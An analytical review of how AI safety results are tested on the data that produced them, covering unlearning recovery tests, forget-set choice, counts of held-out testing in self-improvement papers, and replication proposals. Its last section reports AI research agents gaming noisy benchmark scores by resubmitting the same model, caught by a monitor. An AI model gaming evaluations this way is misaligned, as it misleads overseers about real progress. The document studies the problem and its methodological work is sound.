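A model may fail every question after unlearning because it has learned not to output a whole class of facts that it still stores. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and dividing them into five parts. They applied an unlearning method to all five parts, retrained the model on four (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth (157 facts). Retraining on the other four can't teach the model the fifth part, so if accuracy there returns, the information must have survived the unlearning.

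The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its initial training, the rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These results are for settings that kept almost all of the model's accuracy on other subjects.

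The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because the tests were multiple-choice and guessing scores about 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of about 38%.

Invented facts gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for random names, then removed them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, not much above chance. They suspect that facts added by a short extra round of training are superficial and easier to erase. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result matters for TOFU, because facts about its invented authors are also added this way. Methods that succeed on TOFU may do worse on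 knowledge from a model's original training.

As a control, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birth years. Its best score on the held-out part was 31.2%, and even the small excess over 25% may be a selection effect. They tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result on the same 157 questions. By the selection formula, the best of 36 useless settings would score up to 7 points too high. This selection inflates both parts of the recovery rate, so it should distort the rate less.

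A further check used a model built to store birth years in its early layers and hide some of them with its later layers. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, but it could miss knowledge if a method hides each fact separately.

### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these tests may add information to the model and then count it as information that survived unlearning. They propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible ("minimal information injection") and should cover the ways people will use the model, including free writing ("downstream task awareness").

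Their best evidence for the first principle comes from TOFU. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although its training had included nothing about the fictional authors in those questions. Some of the rise may come from practice with the format, and some from hints in the questions. For example, each author's name was generated to fit a place and year of birth, so a name can reveal a birthplace. A similar rise after retraining an unlearned model would therefore not prove that the model had retained any of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

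The evidence about prompts is weaker. An earlier study raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% by placing an optimised string of 100 tokens before them. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the string had room for the answers, but the earlier researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so they had no way to encode the answers to the rest.

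Feng and colleagues also optimised a string on a model that they had overtrained on the test questions. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain could come from leaked knowledge or from help with the multiple-choice format. Comparing this string with one optimised on a model that had not seen the answers would distinguish between these explanations.

The second principle has clearer support. With the optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. The format also changed which method looked better. In one comparison of written answers, RMU made the correct answer harder to elicit than in the original model, while NPO made it easier. Because 53.9% is far above chance for 1,300 questions, the low score on written answers shows that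 the model couldn't easily use the knowledge in that format, not that the knowledge was gone.

Thaker and colleagues' harmless changes are the safest of these tests under the first principle, because joining two questions adds no facts about either author. Some rewordings are less safe. *Cascade* (2026) sets out five ways to ask each TOFU question, one of which gives the model a partial cue to the answer. Multi-hop questions can give similar help. Repeated sampling gives the model more guesses but no new information, and a comparison with an untrained model can correct for the extra guesses.

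Retraining adds the most information, and the control with birth years addresses the objection well for that dataset. No equivalent control exists for facts from the original training, since no copy of the model lacks them. The 88% therefore depends on the assumption that the held-out facts are hard to infer from the others. That is plausible for the years of unrelated events and less certain for questions on academic subjects. After retraining, Deeb and Roger tested only multiple-choice answers, so by the second principle their result may not extend to free writing.

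Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, and retraining it on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The retraining probably didn't teach the model the answers, since five examples of harmless text can hardly contain hundreds of them.

### Choosing the forget set

All these tests start from a given forget set, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is a separate problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) notes that benchmarks with invented people are designed so that the forget set matches what the model has memorised. A real request might name only a song, whose words can be scattered across many documents. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training collection.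 Elsewhere, its lyrics turned up in computer code and a sandwich review.

The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 songs and 50 books. Each request is for a model to stop reproducing 50 works and leave the others alone. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100. The researchers built some forget sets by searching training data for text that matched the requested works. They built others directly from the works, including the passages used in the test, and present this second approach as a stress test, not a practical method.

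The table shows how much three unlearning algorithms reduced the number of extractable passages, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The search results come from a keyword search of one training collection.

| Forget set | Algorithm | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
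| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% |

When the forget set came from search results instead of the test passages, SimNPO lost 89.5 points and UNDIAL lost 1.8. A same-data test would therefore rate the two algorithms equally, although SimNPO hardly works with a forget set that a developer could assemble. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones meant more training, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

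The last column shows that whenever one of the three algorithms suppressed most of the requested passages, it also suppressed most of the passages from works nobody had asked it to forget. A score of 100% on the forget set therefore does little to show whether the method targeted those works or made the model bad at reciting anything. With the test passages, SimNPO also lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books by 21.9 points, though the request was only to stop reproducing their text.

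## How common the practice is

The nearest published counts of evaluation practice cover other kinds of research, so they do not show how often researchers test steering vectors, probes, jailbreak defences, audit findings or unlearning methods on the data that produced them. The closest count covers studies of self-improving AI systems. Of the studies that a human coder checked, fewer than half reported a test on tasks that were not used to choose the system.

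### Studies of self-improving AI

Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who derived the "null loop" result, searched the preprint site arXiv for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 173 by October 2026. In 114 of these, researchers ran a loop that proposes changes to an AI system and keeps some of them, and reported how well it worked. In 90 of the 114, they called their own system recursively self-improving. The table shows how those 90 studies separated the final test from development.

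| Final test | Studies |
|---|---|
| On tasks unused for any selection | 54 |
| On tasks also used for some selection | 14 |
| Only partly on held-out tasks | 5 |
| Separation not stated | 8 |
| Only on the development tasks | 9 |

The share of studies that tested their system beyond the development tasks is 90% on a loose measure, which counts the first four rows, and 60% on a strict one, which counts only the first. The 14 studies in the second row are easy to mistake for careful ones because they kept the test tasks out of the loop, but they then, for example, used those tasks to choose a checkpoint or reported the best score they had seen. The strict measure doesn't separate same-source from new-source tests, so some of the 54 studies it counts may have tested only on more tasks of the same kind.

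The practice appears similarly common in papers without this label. Of 20 works that another survey listed as representative of self-improvement research, 19 met the loose measure and 9 met the strict one.

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments included development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. One coding system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. In another system, Athanor, 19 of 23 top candidates scored higher at first than they did on average when re-evaluated with new random seeds. However, 24 out of 114 is not a failure rate, because most of the other studies didn't report development and test scores in a form that would reveal a gap.

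### An AI coder that was too generous

A language model did the first round of coding for this count. A human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text, without knowing which code was the model's, and sided with the human 174 times.

Of the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, the model had passed 66% on the strict measure, but the final figure was 41%. Among the 22 that use the self-improvement label, 10 passed in the final count, or 45%. Because there are so few studies, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 27% to 65%. The published 60% combines these 10 with 44 of the other 68 labelled studies (65%). No human individually checked the codes for those 68 on this measure.

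The model's and the human's labels on the strict measure matched for 67% of the sample. About 48% would have matched by chance, given the share of yes labels from each. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.36.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't test why the model was too generous. One likely reason is that researchers usually announce a held-out test set prominently but may disclose only in an appendix that they also used it to choose a checkpoint. A coder who misses the appendix will pass the paper. The first version of the rules may also have been too vague. After Chen, Zhu and Zheng spelled out which choices disqualify a test, the recoded share for the 29 studies fell from 66% to 41%, the same as the final figure.

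That match comes from a same-data test, since the researchers wrote the new rules after studying the disagreements over those same papers. The revised coding gave 64% for the other 85 studies. The gap between 64% and 41% could be partly chance, but only a fresh human-coded sample would show how accurate the new rules are.

Language models can classify papers well on simpler features. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used one to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Its F1 score was above 90% for six of nine items, such as whether the researchers shared their code. These items only require the coder to find a statement in the text, whereas passing a paper on the strict measure requires the coder to establish that the test data influenced no decision. One of the nine items was whether a paper specifies its dataset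 splits, but a researcher can describe a split fully and still use the test data to choose a probe's layer.

### Alignment papers and other fields

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot count of ten alignment papers: four on training from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share that do is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes from this that independent verification can't be common in the field.

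I think the pilot supports a weaker conclusion. A paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result, because other teams usually start work after it comes out. A better measure would be whether anyone had verified each paper within, say, two years. Navaie was the only coder, though a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. The pilot also didn't record data reuse. A paper can lack outside verification and still include an excellent test on data from a new source, or it can have outside verification of a result that depends on one dataset.

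The best-known count from another field is closer to the question. *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined 134 brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 42% contained at least one analysis that selected data and then tested an effect on the same data without correcting for the selection. Another 14% described their methods too briefly to tell. These figures resemble the 12 of 22 self-improvement studies that failed the strict measure, but the brain imaging count includes papers with any circular analysis, even a minor one, while the newer count is based on the main test of the final system.

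Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage is larger, but it can't be turned into a rate because it has no matching count of papers without leakage. They collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, with 294 affected papers in total. A later update raised the total to 648. The total grows as more people look for leakage.

### Examples from the five kinds of result

The table gives one example of each kind of test from the studies already discussed. For the same-data tests, the reused choice or data is in brackets. The examples are instructive cases from selected papers, so they don't show how common each kind of test is.

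| Kind of result | Same-data test | Same-source test | New-source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Panickssery and colleagues (layer) | Tan and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
| Linear probes | Natarajan and colleagues (instructions) | *Rift* | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
| Jailbreak defences | Neves and colleagues (threshold) | Akhi, random split | Fomin, datasets left out |
| Reward model audits | Lai and colleagues (biases kept) | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
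| Unlearning | Reisizadeh and colleagues (training questions) | Thaker and colleagues, half of the questions held out | Jha and colleagues, forget set from search results |

In four of the five same-data examples, the researchers used the test data only to choose something. A count based on identical items in the training and test sets would miss all four.

### What a proper count would need

A survey of these five kinds of result would start with a sampling frame, a list of every paper that could be chosen. Researchers could build the list by running fixed searches for each kind of result over a fixed period, publish the search terms, and draw papers from it at random. The searches should cover alternative names, because some researchers call steering "activation engineering" or "representation engineering". The list should also include posts from research blogs, where alignment researchers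 publish some of their experiments. Whether a paper is eligible must not depend on how its result turned out.

The coders should judge individual claims, since one paper can test a probe on new datasets and a steering vector only on its derivation data. For each main claim, they would list the data behind the reported score and answer these questions:

- Did the researchers use any of these items, or near-copies of them, to derive the result?
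- Did they use any of them to choose a layer, strength, threshold, prompt, random seed or stopping point?
- Do the items come from the same dataset, generator or template as the derivation data?
- Did the same grader score both development and the final test?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the test is a same-data test. Otherwise, the third question separates same-source from new-source tests. The fourth needs its own column because a shared grader can inflate results in any of the three types of test. "Not stated" has to be a separate answer to every question. For example, the loose measure in the count of self-improvement studies included eight papers that didn't say how the test tasks related to development. Without them, the measure would have been 81%.

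Two people should code every paper independently and report how often they agreed before any discussion, with a third person settling the differences. If the disagreements lead to new rules, the coders should test those rules on papers they haven't seen. A language model could do a first pass over a much larger set, as long as people code a random sample of it and use that sample to correct the shares estimated for the whole set.

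For a share p and a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the number of papers needed is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / E²

The required sample is largest when p is 0.5. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 97 papers, and a margin of 5 takes 385. Estimating p to within 10 points for each of the five kinds would take 485 papers, or fewer if a kind has few eligible papers. For example, if only 200 eligible papers on steering vectors existed, a sample of 66 would be enough.

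The formula accounts only for sampling error, not mistakes in coding. Suppose that 40% of papers pass the strict measure and that coders wrongly pass a quarter of the rest. The census would report about 55%, no matter how many papers it included.

### Reporting rules

The practice would be easier to count if researchers stated how they had used their test data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a reporting standard that depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that their system is better would report a comparison on tasks they had not used for any selection. They would also state how they chose the reported checkpoint, how many candidates they tried, and how the final grader relates to the one used in development. If they had scored many candidates, they would add a null control. Researchers who make a smaller claim, such as that a system blocks 50 named jailbreak prompts, would report less.

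*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that gathers benchmark results and flags missing information. Its framework includes one field for splits and holdouts and another for contamination. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second party's result to compare it with.

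The cards, though, describe tests of models rather than of alignment methods. Published results also rarely mention decisions made before and during a run, such as pilot runs, so Reuel and colleagues leave these to linked records such as preregistrations. A card could therefore be complete without revealing that someone had tried a steering vector at 32 layers on the test questions.

The predict-intervene-validate procedure is stricter, because it fixes the settings before the test. Bugaud designed it in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* for claims about how a network works internally. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it blind on models that were not used to form it, then changes the supposed mechanism inside the network, with controls, to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Finally, the researcher tests the claim under new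 conditions with every setting frozen.

In Bugaud's own trial, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds fixed in advance. The mechanism that survived predicted the outcome in 300 new models with an AUROC of 0.97. These were small recurrent networks, and training hundreds of them takes little compute. A researcher who studies large language models may have only a handful of suitable models to set aside for testing.

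Rules alone may not change much. Coakley and colleagues studied five conferences. Four introduced reproducibility checklists, and the fifth added an optional statement. They compared the yearly trend in seven documentation items at each conference before and after the change. Improvement sped up in only 15 of the 35 cases, about what chance would produce. Documentation was already improving before the checklists, and some items had little room left to improve, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit.

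### Replication

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. Their draft guidelines include testing explanations on held-out distributions, running methods on scrambled labels, and trying steering on varied benchmarks. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open-source replications of safety and interpretability work.

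*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for a team that would replicate AI safety experiments, beginning with a summer pilot. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then check, for example, whether the effect appears in only one family of models and whether the baselines were fair. Rebuilding alone wouldn't reveal a selection effect. If a paper reports the best of 32 layers on 50 questions, anyone who repeats the search on the same model and questions should get the same inflated score. To detect the inflation, the replicators would have to keep the layer the paper chose and test it on new questions they wrote themselves.

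The team plans to favour papers that are influential, that other research depends on, or that seem unlikely to replicate or generalise. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but the share that fails won't be an estimate of the failure rate across the whole field. Discussing the plan, one commenter suggested that AI companies already replicate useful methods when they adopt them. The plan's author doubted this and replied that outsiders wouldn't see the results anyway.

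### A search by AI researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a large automated search followed by tests on other data. Teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods, usually 150 to 220 of them, and saw how each one scored on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test examples. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

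gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), but acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases these figures upwards. Some agents exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One of the 26 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

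The researchers kept another benchmark hidden for each failure, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Eight of the hidden benchmarks came from a different dataset. The other two, for power seeking and privacy, were same-source tests because they used unused parts of datasets the agents were also optimising for. The researchers also used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to examine further, and they acknowledge that this makes the benchmarks validation data for that choice. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst of it from 1 to 10.

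More of the gain carried over to Petri for prompt injection than for deception, the two failures that Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined most closely. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1, compared with 79% of the gap on the benchmarks used for optimisation. For deception, the winning method lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The scales measure different things, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. A deception method from the middle of the rankings did as well on Petri as the winner, which suggests that the winner's additional benchmark gains brought little real improvement. The researchers leave that open because they tested only four methods per failure.

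When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, almost none of the improvement transferred to other benchmarks. A method that closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt injection benchmark widened it by 11.9% on a second and closed 2.0% on a third. For jailbreaks, three larger teams each optimised a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the benchmarks that team had not optimised by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench team's agents had never seen a test example, so anyone reporting only their HarmBench scores could have truthfully said that the test set was held out.
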